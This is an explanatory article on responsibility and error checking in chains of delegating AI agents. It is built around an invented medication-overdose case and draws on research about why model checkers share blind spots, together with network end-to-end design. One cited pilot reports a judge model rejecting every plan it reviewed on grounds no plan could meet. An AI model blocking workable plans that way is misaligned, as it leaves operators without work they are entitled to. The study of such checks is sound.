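# Responsibility for harm in chains of AI agents

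## How AI agents delegate, and where responsibility becomes unclear

An AI agent is a computer program that plans and takes actions towards a goal a person has set. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system that answers questions in a chatbot. There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives the usual features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps.

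AI agents now delegate parts of their work to other agents, often ones built by a different company, and act on the results. When a wrong result leads to someone getting hurt, it can be hard to tell which company should have caught the error and which should pay for the harm. Lawyers have long dealt with people who delegate and with products made of many parts, and engineers have long dealt with networks of unreliable components. In most of those cases a person put the chain together, but software can now do so by itself while the job is running.

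### How a task travels along a chain

A language model only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are programs that look something up, send a message, write to a database or make a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a request with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as text for the model to read. This is a tool call, and one request from a person can set off several. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), a ChatGPT user asks for help preparing for a meeting, and the answer may take calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

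One agent can also call another as if it were a tool. An orchestrating agent splits a task, chooses agents or tools for the parts, and combines their results. The agents it calls are its sub-agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how four agents might write a financial report. The orchestrating agent sends one sub-agent to collect market news and company filings. Another extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and a third runs code to look for trends in those figures. The orchestrating agent then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. The agent that looks for trends has to rely on the figures it receives, unless someone has built it to check them against the filings.

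A sub-agent may also delegate. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that an agent's whole task may be to find other agents and give them work. They also argue that delegating a task involves handing over some authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. In their view, current systems mostly divide up the work and neglect the transfer of authority and responsibility.

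When AI agents delegate tasks to other agents or tools, they form a delegation chain. Each point where a task or result is passed on is a hand-off. The agent or tool that produces an output is upstream, and the agent that receives the output and acts on it is downstream. A sub-agent is therefore upstream of the agent that called it, even though the request went the other way.

Two open protocols connect the parts of these chains. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and it has become the standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data, according to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) explains that each agent publishes an "agent card", which lists its abilities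 in a standard format and gives the address where it takes requests. Any other agent can look up the card and send a task without a human arranging the hand-off.

Chains of this kind already cross company boundaries in ordinary use. Huawei uses A2A to link Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, to the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect, so a user can start a call or send a message through the assistant. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports live use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. For connections to tools, MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. It is clear enough that use is growing, but these figures come from the bodies that host and promote the protocols. A supporting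 organisation is not necessarily a heavy user, and the size of the increase in MCP calls is hard to judge without the starting number.

### The parties behind each link

Every agent involves several parties. The model developer trains the language model. The agent developer builds the agent around that model and gives it instructions and access to tools. A tool operator runs a service that the agent calls. The deployer runs the agent for itself or its customers, and the user gives it tasks or acts on its output. IMDA lists much the same roles, adds the platforms on which developers build their agents, and notes that one organisation can fill several roles, as when a firm both builds and deploys an agent. In a chain of three agents, there may be three agent developers, each relying on a different model developer, and the user may know the name of only one of them.

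Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it has no legal personality and no money. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that attempts to present an AI system as a legal entity have failed, and they expect future attempts to fail too. In their account, the ultimate principal, the party for whom the agents work, is always a human. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Agentic AI Part II*, also expects American courts to turn to the person or company that deployed the agent.

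Since 1 January 2026, a California statute called AB 316 has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, observes that this rule works well enough for one agent with one developer. It does not settle what happens when three companies' systems interact and each company blames the other two.

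### The dosage example

The invented case used here follows the structure of Srinivasan's example, in which agent A from company X hands off to agent B from company Y, which then calls agent C from company Z.

A home-care firm gives its carers a digital assistant, agent A, which company X built. One patient takes a strong liquid painkiller. The correct dose is 5 milligrams, and each millilitre of the liquid contains 20 milligrams of the drug, so the carer should measure out a quarter of a millilitre.

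1. The carer asks A how much to give at the evening visit.
2. A does not hold the patient's medication record. It finds records agent B, which company Y built, through B's published description, and sends B the question.
3. B calls C, a dose-lookup tool that company Z runs.
4. C returns "5 ml" where it should have returned "5 mg".
5. B writes a one-line summary, "evening dose: 5 ml", and leaves out where the figure came from.
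6. A passes the line to the carer, who gives the patient 5 millilitres. That is 100 milligrams, twenty times the correct dose, and the overdose injures the patient.

The home-care firm has a contract with X. It has none with Y or Z, and nobody at the firm has heard of either.

The error started in Z's tool, but the others had chances to stop it. B could have kept the source with the figure, and A could have compared the dose with the strength of the liquid. The carer might have questioned a full teaspoon of a strong painkiller, but might well not have, with six more visits that evening and a confident answer from an assistant that is usually right. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero borrow a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that an agent carries out without critical thought. The request for an evening dose fell within that zone for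 A and B because nothing in it looked forbidden. In a long chain, each agent can become "an unthinking router" of whatever it receives.

In a variant of the case, the same error costs the patient only money, because nobody takes a wrong dose. A is reordering the patient's medicine when it receives the wrong figure, so it orders twenty times as much as the patient needs. The pharmacy refuses to take the surplus back, and the patient has to pay the bill.

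The two versions contain the same engineering failure, but their legal outcomes can be very different. The European Union's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault for injury to people, but not for lost money. The injured patient can use that rule, but the patient with the surplus medicine has to look elsewhere, probably first to the terms of a contract. Those terms may not help, since ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves the losses of an AI agent with the customer.

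### Who should have checked, who is to blame, who pays

IMDA says organisations that deploy agents "remain accountable" for what those agents do. For the home-care firm, this could mean that it should have tested A's answers before carers relied on them, that it is to blame for the injury, or that it owes the patient money even if it was careful. These are separate claims, and much of the confusion about agents comes from conflating them.

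Duty determines who should have checked, and it is set before anything goes wrong. It should depend on who was able to check and how easily. Fault determines who is to blame, and it depends on how each party's actions compare with what it should have done. Liability determines who pays, and it may depend on fault, a contract, a statute, or who sold the product.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case, two American lawyers gave a court a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. As Gabison and Xian recount it, the judge punished the lawyers and their firm, while OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, bore no responsibility. Although ChatGPT produced the false citations, the lawyers had the duty to give the court accurate information, and they made matters worse by standing by the citations for weeks. Responsibility was easy to assign because the chain was short and ended with trained professionals who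 had a clear duty. By contrast, the chain in the dosage example ends with a carer who asked a reasonable question and got a clear answer.

The answers can differ in other ways. Y may have had a duty to keep sources attached but not be at fault, if B normally keeps them attached and Y had taken every sensible precaution. Z may be clearly at fault but pay nothing because it has gone bankrupt. X may have to pay even if nobody can identify anything it did wrong.

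### Four legal terms

Liability for careless conduct is usually based on negligence. Open Casebook's legal textbook *Negligent Torts* defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care that injures someone or damages property. Courts often measure reasonable care by what an ordinary, prudent person would have done. The victim has to prove that the defendant owed a duty, fell short of it, and caused the harm by doing so. To win a negligence claim against X, the patient would need to show that a careful developer would have made A compare the dose with the strength of the liquid.

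Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable however careful it was. The victim must still show that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm and, for a product, usually that it was defective. Gabison and Xian explain that American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities and to many claims about products. If a court treated C as a product, Z could be liable for the wrong unit even if it had the best testing in the industry.

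Both rules identify who is liable, but when several parties are, the victim also needs to know how much to claim from each. Under joint and several liability, the victim may claim the whole loss from any one of them. The law firm Kennedys warns in *The consequences of being even 1% liable* that many defendants in American courts believe they can owe no more than their own percentage of the fault, and often discover otherwise. The rule makes most sense where nobody can divide the harm. In an example of easily divided harm from *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, one wrongdoer wounds the victim's arm and another the leg, so each can pay for the wound they caused. An overdose can't be divided this way, because B and C did not cause separate parts of the injury. Gabison and Xian expect courts to resort to joint and several liability when they cannot separate the agents' contributions.

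The party that pays has recourse, a right to recover part of the money from the others responsible, according to LSD.law's *Joint and several liability*. American lawyers usually call this right "contribution".

Suppose the patient's loss is 100,000 euros, and a court puts 10 per cent of the fault on X, 30 per cent on Y and 60 per cent on Z. The patient sues X, the only company whose name the home-care firm knows, and collects all 100,000. X then recovers 30,000 from Y and 60,000 from Z, so its liability share, the part of the loss it finally bears, is 10 per cent. If Z is bankrupt, X recovers only Y's 30,000 and bears 70,000, unless the law divides Z's part between X and Y. The patient is fully compensated in both cases, because joint and several liability moves the risk of a missing or insolvent defendant from the victim to the other defendants, who can recover through recourse only what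 the remaining companies are able to pay.

### Why chains are harder than single agents

All four terms are much older than AI agents, and courts already use them when several companies contributed to one accident. They are harder to apply to chains of agents because of how the chains form and what each party can see.

A chose B from a published description while the carer waited, and nobody at the home-care firm or at X took part in the choice. B may have chosen C in the same way. On another evening, A might have picked a different records agent. Srinivasan argues that the law on component parts assumes that someone fixed the parts in advance, which did not happen here. The duty to check suppliers is also harder to meet, because a firm can vet a supplier it has already picked much more easily than one its software will pick later.

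No party sees the whole chain. A2A lets agents delegate tasks to each other without sharing internal memory. The Linux Foundation counts this as a strength, and companies have good reasons to want it, including patients' privacy. But it also means that each company sees only its own part of the chain. Z sees a lookup request and may not know that a carer is standing at a bedside. Y sees a question from A and an answer from C. The home-care firm sees A's reply, and according to Srinivasan, a deployer may not even know which other agents took part. The patient, who has to prove the case, sees the least. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many parties contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to hold any of them to account. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues apply the term to large systems of agents, and doubt that any central overseer could keep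 track.

Harm may also come from the combination of agents alone. IMDA warns that several agents working together can behave in ways that testing each agent separately would not predict, and that testing is even harder when the agents belong to different organisations. In a variant of the dosage example, C returns the bare number 5, and Z's documentation states that all doses are in milligrams. Y built B for sources that report liquid medicines in millilitres, so B adds "ml". Because C works as documented and B handles its usual sources correctly, Z and Y could each test their own software at length and find nothing wrong, but the carer would still measure out 5 millilitres.

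## How errors spread through a chain, and what a check is worth

A chain of agents can fail often even when each agent rarely does. If step k succeeds with probability rₖ, and a failure at one step makes a failure at another no more or less likely, the whole chain of n steps succeeds with probability

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

A chain of ten steps, each right 98 per cent of the time, is right about 82 per cent of the time. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, does the same calculation for three agents reviewing a contract, each right 85 per cent of the time. Together they are right about 61 per cent of the time, although each returns a confident answer and nothing looks wrong at any hand-off.

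The formula is only a rough guide. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 language models real documents from 52 professions and asked for edits in pairs, an edit and then its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. A perfect model would return the original. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted a quarter of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 per cent after its first pair of edits, and ten pairs at that rate would multiply out to 72 per cent, but it actually finished at 80.9. For GPT 5.4 the product is 56 per cent and the real score was 71.5. One likely reason is that the fragile parts of a document break early and leave less to break later. (The score also measures how much of a document survives, which isn't quite a probability of success.)

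The same results show that short tests can miss large differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1 per cent, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1 per cent. Each test used a single model from early 2026 or before, editing the same files repeatedly, so the figures may not apply to newer models or to chains of different agents.

### One check or ten

A company can check the work at each hand-off (a hop-by-hop check) or check the final result against the original purpose (an end-to-end check). Suppose either kind catches and repairs 80 per cent of the errors that reach it.

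With a check at every hand-off, the error rate of each step falls from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and the ten-step chain succeeds 96.1 per cent of the time. With a single check at the end, about 18.3 per cent of runs reach the check with an error and it misses a fifth of those, so 96.3 per cent of runs end correctly. The single check does slightly better than the ten because the calculation assumes that it can repair a run with two errors all at once, while the checks at each hand-off have to catch both errors separately.

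On these numbers, hop-by-hop checks are not worth doing, which fits an old principle of network design that the decisive check belongs at the ends. But the calculation assumes that an error is as easy to find at the end as at the start, and that nobody has acted on it in the meantime. It also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes it is looking for.

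### Errors that become harder to find

An error is usually easiest to find while it is still next to its source. Agents can hold only a limited amount of text, and *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) warns that an agent may lose the record of a patient's allergies when it cuts older text to make room. In the dosage example, B's summary leaves out the source of the figure, so anyone who checks A's reply sees "evening dose: 5 ml" and has to find the medication record again.

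Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how much harder errors become to find as they move along a chain. They built a chain of four agents on GPT-4o mini. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote these up as prose, and the fourth reviewed the text for consistency without seeing the filings. Across 140 questions, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the first agent's output, mostly by 15 to 40 per cent. They then asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims at each stage, also without the filings. It detected 72.0 per cent of the errors after the first stage and 50.9 per cent after the last. A simple program that compared numbers with the reference answers detected 91.9 per cent and 67.1 per cent. By the last stage, a false cost figure may have become a growth rate and then a sentence about cost pressure,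 and the original number may no longer appear.

With GPT-4o's rates, the two approaches no longer tie in the ten-step chain. Checks that repair 72.0 per cent of errors at every hand-off raise the chain's success rate to 94.5 per cent, while a single final check that repairs 50.9 per cent raises it to 91.0 per cent. Checking every hand-off therefore has a real advantage, but 3.5 percentage points is a modest gain for ten times as many checks.

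Singh and Pawar report a much larger advantage. In a further experiment, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.7 per cent of the false figures survived with no checks, 58.4 per cent with a check at the end, and 16.2 per cent with checks at every hand-off. However, their end check could not lower the count, because no agent was left to correct the errors it flagged. An end check that could send the report back would probably have removed many of the errors, because the comparison program could still find two thirds of them at the last stage. The checks also relied on reference answers, which few companies would have in ordinary use.

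Two details of the experiment are more reliable. First, errors were easier to catch than to correct. The hop-by-hop checks caught 76.9 per cent of the false figures, but the chain corrected only 54.0 per cent, often because the next agent deleted the wrong number without putting in the right one. Second, the check after the first agent alone caught 75.4 per cent, so the other two added almost nothing. If the three checks had missed errors independently, 10.6 per cent of the false figures would have survived instead of 16.2 per cent. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to numbers in an unexpected format, which the same program fails to match at every check.

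An end-to-end check also needs to come before anyone does something irreversible, and a long chain can include several irreversible actions. In the dosage example, the last useful moment for a check is before the carer measures out the liquid. In the version where A reorders the medicine, it is before A sends the order. An agent halfway along a chain may also make a payment or delete a file, and a check of the final report comes too late to prevent that.

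### Checkers with the same blind spots

The obvious way to check a language model cheaply is to ask another one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what slips past both. Let p₁ be the chance that the first model accepts a false claim, p₂ the chance that the checker does, and ρ the correlation between their mistakes. Both accept the claim with probability

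p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In all three cases below, the first model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the checker 5 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, so the checker catches 95 per cent of the first model's errors. In the worst case, the first model also makes every mistake the checker makes, and the checker catches only half of the first model's errors. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.3, both are wrong about 2.5 per cent of the time and the checker catches about 75 per cent.

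A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on true and false statements, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Both models accepted 9.8 per cent of false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9 per cent when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, the share was 8.4 per cent for the same family and 8.9 per cent for different families. Choosing a checker from a different developer therefore helped very little. However, the models judged fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may correlate more when one model reviews what another has written.

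Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

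Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Some of the shared errors may therefore be cases where the models differ from human convention in the same way. But the pattern also appears on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, against 90.5 for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not remove the shared errors.

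*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to agreement between models, but it includes a case much like the dosage example. Four models answered a chemistry question with the energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. All four followed the same convention, so comparing their answers could not reveal the mistake. Similarly, A, B and a model checking them might all find "5 ml" normal because it is a common dose for liquid medicines.

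*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the best evidence for using a different model. Song used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. One review by a fresh session of the model that wrote them, plus one by a different model, found 56.7 per cent of the errors. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come more from the second model's skill than from its being a different model. A weaker outside model was no better than the original one. Song worked alone and excluded some records of uncertain origin, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Even the mixed pair found well under the 80 per cent used in the arithmetic above.

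It seems sensible to put a checker's accuracy ahead of its difference from the model it checks, but this has limits because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. A check that uses no language model is often more independent. For example, a program that multiplies a dose in millilitres by the strength of the liquid can also go wrong, but it won't accept 5 ml because that sounds normal, as a language model might.

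### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that the work contains an error, c the chance that the check catches it, and H the size of the harm. Without a check, the expected harm is p × H. A check removes p × c × H of it, if somebody can repair the error cheaply once it is known. The check costs k to run, and when the work is correct it may still raise a false alarm, with chance f and cost F. So it pays when

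p × c × H > k + (1 − p) × f × F

The harm in the dosage example was 100,000 euros. If one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose, the expected harm is 10 euros per question.

A can run a cheap check by multiplying the dose by the strength of the liquid and comparing the result with the normal range for the drug. For this patient, it would get 100 milligrams, which is outside that range, and stop. Suppose the check catches 80 per cent of dangerous doses, costs 1 cent to run, and wrongly stops 1 per cent of correct answers, each of which then needs a 12-euro call to a pharmacist. The check would save 8 euros per question and cost about 13 cents.

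An expensive check has the pharmacist review every answer and catches 95 per cent of dangerous doses. It saves 9.50 euros and costs 12, before counting false alarms. If A already runs the cheap check, only 2 euros of expected harm are left, and the pharmacist can save at most 1.90 of that. It makes far more sense to call the pharmacist only when the cheap check stops an answer, and the 13 cents already include the cost of calls for false alarms.

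These inputs are invented. In practice, the error rate is the hardest to know, because X has no record of how often Z's tool gets a unit wrong. The pharmacist's full review is worth doing only if more than about one dose in 7,900 is dangerous, but the cheap check is still worth doing at one in 600,000.

A check's value depends just as much on the size of the harm. If the wrong figure leads only to a surplus order worth 400 euros, the same cheap check saves about 3 cents but still costs 13, nearly all of it from false alarms. The check becomes worthwhile again if a false alarm means the patient answers a quick question about the quantity instead of waiting for a pharmacist.

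False alarm rates vary widely. Singh and Pawar found one wrong alarm among 266 interventions by their number-matching program. Song found in earlier work that a second round of review by the same model raised false alarms by 62 per cent without finding more errors. False alarms also lower c, which the formula doesn't show, because a carer who gets one every day will learn to click past the real ones.

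### Checking the parts and missing the whole

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) compared rule-based checks with checks by a model acting as judge, inside a working agent. The agent used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters and was tested on questions that need four linked look-ups. The plain agent answered none of the ten questions it attempted, and every run ended at a limit on steps or on the amount of text. A version with rule-based checks and some protection against endless loops answered eight of ten and declined the other two. Across the pilot, the rules made eight of the nine corrections without extra model computation, and the judge made one. The judge also rejected all five plans it reviewed, on the grounds that they did not guarantee what a look-up would return, which no plan can do.

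This pilot is very small, and its ten questions were five questions asked twice. The loop protection may account for much of the improvement, because the plain agent tended to make the same call over and over. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test the loop protection separately.

Their most interesting result is that one version of the agent did much worse when it first split the question into subtasks, which people generally expect to help. Only 1 of the 12 runs that followed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one. This was partly because the subtasks had to share a fixed number of steps, and partly because nothing checked whether the subtasks fitted together. The full design includes a verifier for that, but Afoud and Wu had not yet built it. In one run, a subtask returned a person's name, and the next subtask's question was about "the region" in that result.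 Every individual answer passed its check. A simple check that each subtask returned the type of thing the next one expected would have stopped the run.

The dosage example has the same fault when the number 5 appears without a unit, and only a check that compares units on both sides of the hand-off would catch it.

Larger collections of failures also point to problems between agents. Cemri and colleagues published the first well-known collection in 2025, in *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?*, and sorted the failures into a classification of 14 types called MAST. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about 42 per cent of the failures came from how people had specified the system, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes, and 21 per cent from poor checking. Those figures were based on a little over 200 runs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the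 collection has since grown to 1,642, and treats the three groups as three places to put checks: the instructions each agent gets, the hand-offs, and the test for whether the job is done. Cemri and colleagues doubted that stronger models would be enough. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they compare such systems to human organisations and write that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if the structure is flawed.

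Later work mostly has a narrower focus. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentAsk, which looks only at hand-offs and divides their failures into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. B's missing source would probably count as a data gap. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer agents and found that they wrongly approved faulty output in 9.1 per cent of runs, and that checking failures strongly predicted that the whole task would fail. In a case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents in a sequence produced a confident probability without checking that the evidence they had received had any substance. These collections show what kinds of things go wrong better than they show how often. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*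 (2026), for instance, covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same lapse does no harm.

### How the arrangement of agents changes the spread

Not every system is a straight line, and errors can multiply when agents talk back and forth. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this in the way one might model an infection. Errors grow at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where β is the rate at which an error passes from one agent to another it is connected to, δ is the rate at which agents correct errors, and ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. (This ρ is a property of the network and has nothing to do with the correlation above.) For five agents that all talk to each other, ρ(A) is 4. If β is 0.1, errors grow unless agents correct more than 40 per cent of them in each round. If four of the agents talk only to a central fifth one, ρ(A) is 2 and 20 per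 cent is enough.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) directly tested 260 combinations of model, task and agent arrangement. The tasks included financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering, and the models ranged up to the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Arrangement | Error growth in the agents' working | Turns per task | Tasks completed |
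|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents, results combined | 17.2 | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate each other | 7.8 | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Orchestrating agent with sub-agents | 4.4 | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Orchestrating agent plus debate | 5.1 | 44.3 | 45.2% |

The 17.2 figure comes from an analysis of the text that agents produce while working, and does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. On the tasks themselves, independent agents made 4.6 per cent more factual errors than a single agent, while arrangements in which agents check each other made 22.7 per cent fewer. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other differences between arrangements, error growth by itself did not predict success.

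To do this checking, an orchestrating agent also needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent. It completed about the same share of tasks overall, but its results varied widely by task, improving by 81 per cent on financial analysis and dropping by 50 per cent on a planning game where each step depends on the one before. The rate of numerical mistakes, which include wrong unit conversions, was 18.3 per cent with an orchestrating agent, compared with between 20.9 and 24.1 per cent for a single agent. Adding debate to the orchestration raised the rate to 26.4 per cent.

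Where an error enters may matter more than how the agents are arranged. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put false information into six arrangements of agents. They tested three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the error was in material that all the agents shared, but by about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent. The largest model was the most accurate when no false information was added, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared material was wrong.

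These are short quiz questions, and an error at one agent probably did little damage because the other agents still had the correct articles. But in the dosage chain, C is the only source of the dose. B, A and the carer all rely on its answer, so a wrong unit there has the same effect as an error in the shared material, even though only one tool made it. The best place for an early check is C's answer, before B shortens it.

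## End-to-end arguments from network design

A version of this problem arose in computer networks long before AI agents. Data passes through machines that neither the sender nor the receiver controls, any of those machines can damage it, and somebody has to decide where to check it. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the programs at the ends of a connection, which send and use the data. This became a core design principle of the internet. The network can provide an incomplete version of such a function, which is sometimes worth having because it saves time.

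### The careful file transfer

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a program that copies a file from one computer to another and has to make sure the copy is correct. The transfer takes five steps.

1. The program on the sending computer reads the file from its disk.
2. It hands the file to the network software, which splits it into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to the receiving computer.
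4. Network software on that computer takes the data out of the packets and passes it to the other half of the program.
5. The program writes the file to the receiving computer's disk.

Five things can go wrong. The disk may return wrong data. The software on either computer may copy the data incorrectly. A processor or memory chip may have a momentary fault. The network may lose, change or repeat a packet. Either computer may crash after doing an unknown part of the work.

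A designer could protect every step of a file transfer with spare copies, time limits and retries. Saltzer and colleagues thought this would be uneconomical if failures are rare. It would also require all the software involved to be correct, including software the designer did not write.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" favors a single check at the end of a file transfer. The sending computer stores a checksum with the file, a number calculated from the contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do. After the transfer, the receiving program reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to the sending computer. If the two checksums match, the transfer is complete. If they don't, the program can start again. Repeated failures on the same file suggest that some part of the system needs repair.

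If the network's owner made it perfectly reliable, packets would no longer be lost, changed or repeated. But the disks, the copying software and the memory could still fail, so the program would still need its checksum. With the checksum in place, a better network only reduces the number of retries.

A case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows what can happen without the final check. Computers called gateways connected several local networks there, and the system checked every packet travelling from one gateway to the next. Programmers knew about these checks and assumed that the network was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it copied within its memory. The source files of an operating system passed through this gateway many times, and some were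 damaged. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

The checks between gateways worked as intended, but programmers thought these checks covered more than they did, and so left out the check that would have caught the damage.

### Did it arrive, or did it happen?

Saltzer and colleagues made a similar argument about confirmations. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, sent a confirmation whenever it delivered a message. These confirmations were of little use to applications because the receiving computer could crash after the message arrived but before acting on it. The sender needs confirmation of whether the requested action was carried out, and only the receiving application can reliably provide that.

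Repeated requests raise the same difficulty. A network can remove packets it has accidentally duplicated. But if a program gets no reply and resends its request, the network handles it as a new message, and only the application can recognise it as a repeat.

### Why some checks still belong along the way

The argument allows checks inside the network. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 500 messages arrives whole less than 1 per cent of the time, and a program that checked only at the end would need about 150 attempts on average. Resending the lost messages individually is far more sensible. Saltzer and colleagues accepted lower-level checks for this reason, but treated them as a matter of performance. They pointed out that every application bears the overhead of a check inside the network, even if it does not need the check, and that the network often lacks the information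 to do the job efficiently.

The right amount of checking also depends on the use. The ends of a phone call are the two people, and the telephones are in the middle. If some sound is lost, a short gap does less damage than the delay from resending it, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Someone playing back a recorded message can't do that, so accuracy matters more.

### Responsibility and trust

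Most programs do not follow the end-to-end argument strictly. They rely on the computer's standard network software to deliver a file correctly and never read it back from the disk to check it. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, explains that this is a decision about trust. Errors inside one's own computer are usually rare enough to ignore, and reading every file back would double the use of the disk. Moors argues that where a function belongs depends on who is responsible for it and whether that party can trust the others to help.

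Sometimes this points towards the network. When too many computers send data at once, the internet relies mainly on the senders to slow down. Moors thinks relying on them is naive, because the network is responsible for preventing congestion and a sender that refuses gets better service. The network therefore has no reason to trust senders to slow down.

Moors also identifies two weaknesses in final checks. They cannot catch every error, since a damaged file can happen to produce the right checksum. They may also detect an error without showing which component to replace.

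Clark later took the idea of trust further. In *The end-to-end argument and application design*, he and Blumenthal imagine a person in St. Louis who wants to move a file from San Francisco to Boston. She asks both computers for a checksum and compares the results. The computers are the physical ends of the transfer, but she is the one who wants it done. She also has to trust the computers, because one could corrupt the file and still return the checksum of the good version.

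They therefore propose replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". A function belongs where the people it serves can trust something to perform it properly, which may be in the middle of the network. For example, a mail server can stop a virus before it reaches a vulnerable computer, and can recognise spam more easily because it sees many people's mail. Email has no final confirmation of delivery, but it works because the servers along the way are very reliable. When a volunteer in Africa had to use a server that often lost messages, people there began numbering their emails and confirming the numbers by reply, which gave them their own end-to-end check.

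### What carries over to agents

The strongest reason to apply the argument to agents is that an output can be correct in one use and dangerous in another. In the dosage example, C can compare its answer with its own database, but it has no information about how the carer will use it. Mittal reaches the same conclusion about a proposed software layer for judging other agents' reliability. The layer can make an answer easier to check, but only the application and its human owners have the facts needed to decide whether the answer is right.

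Experiments also show that a message can pass every network check and still be unfit for use. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times and deliberately lost, delayed or damaged messages between them. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign of a problem. When part of a message's content was missing, the share was 76.2 per cent. These messages still had a valid format, so the next agent carried on. Zhou and colleagues cite the end-to-end principle as a reason to check content in the application.

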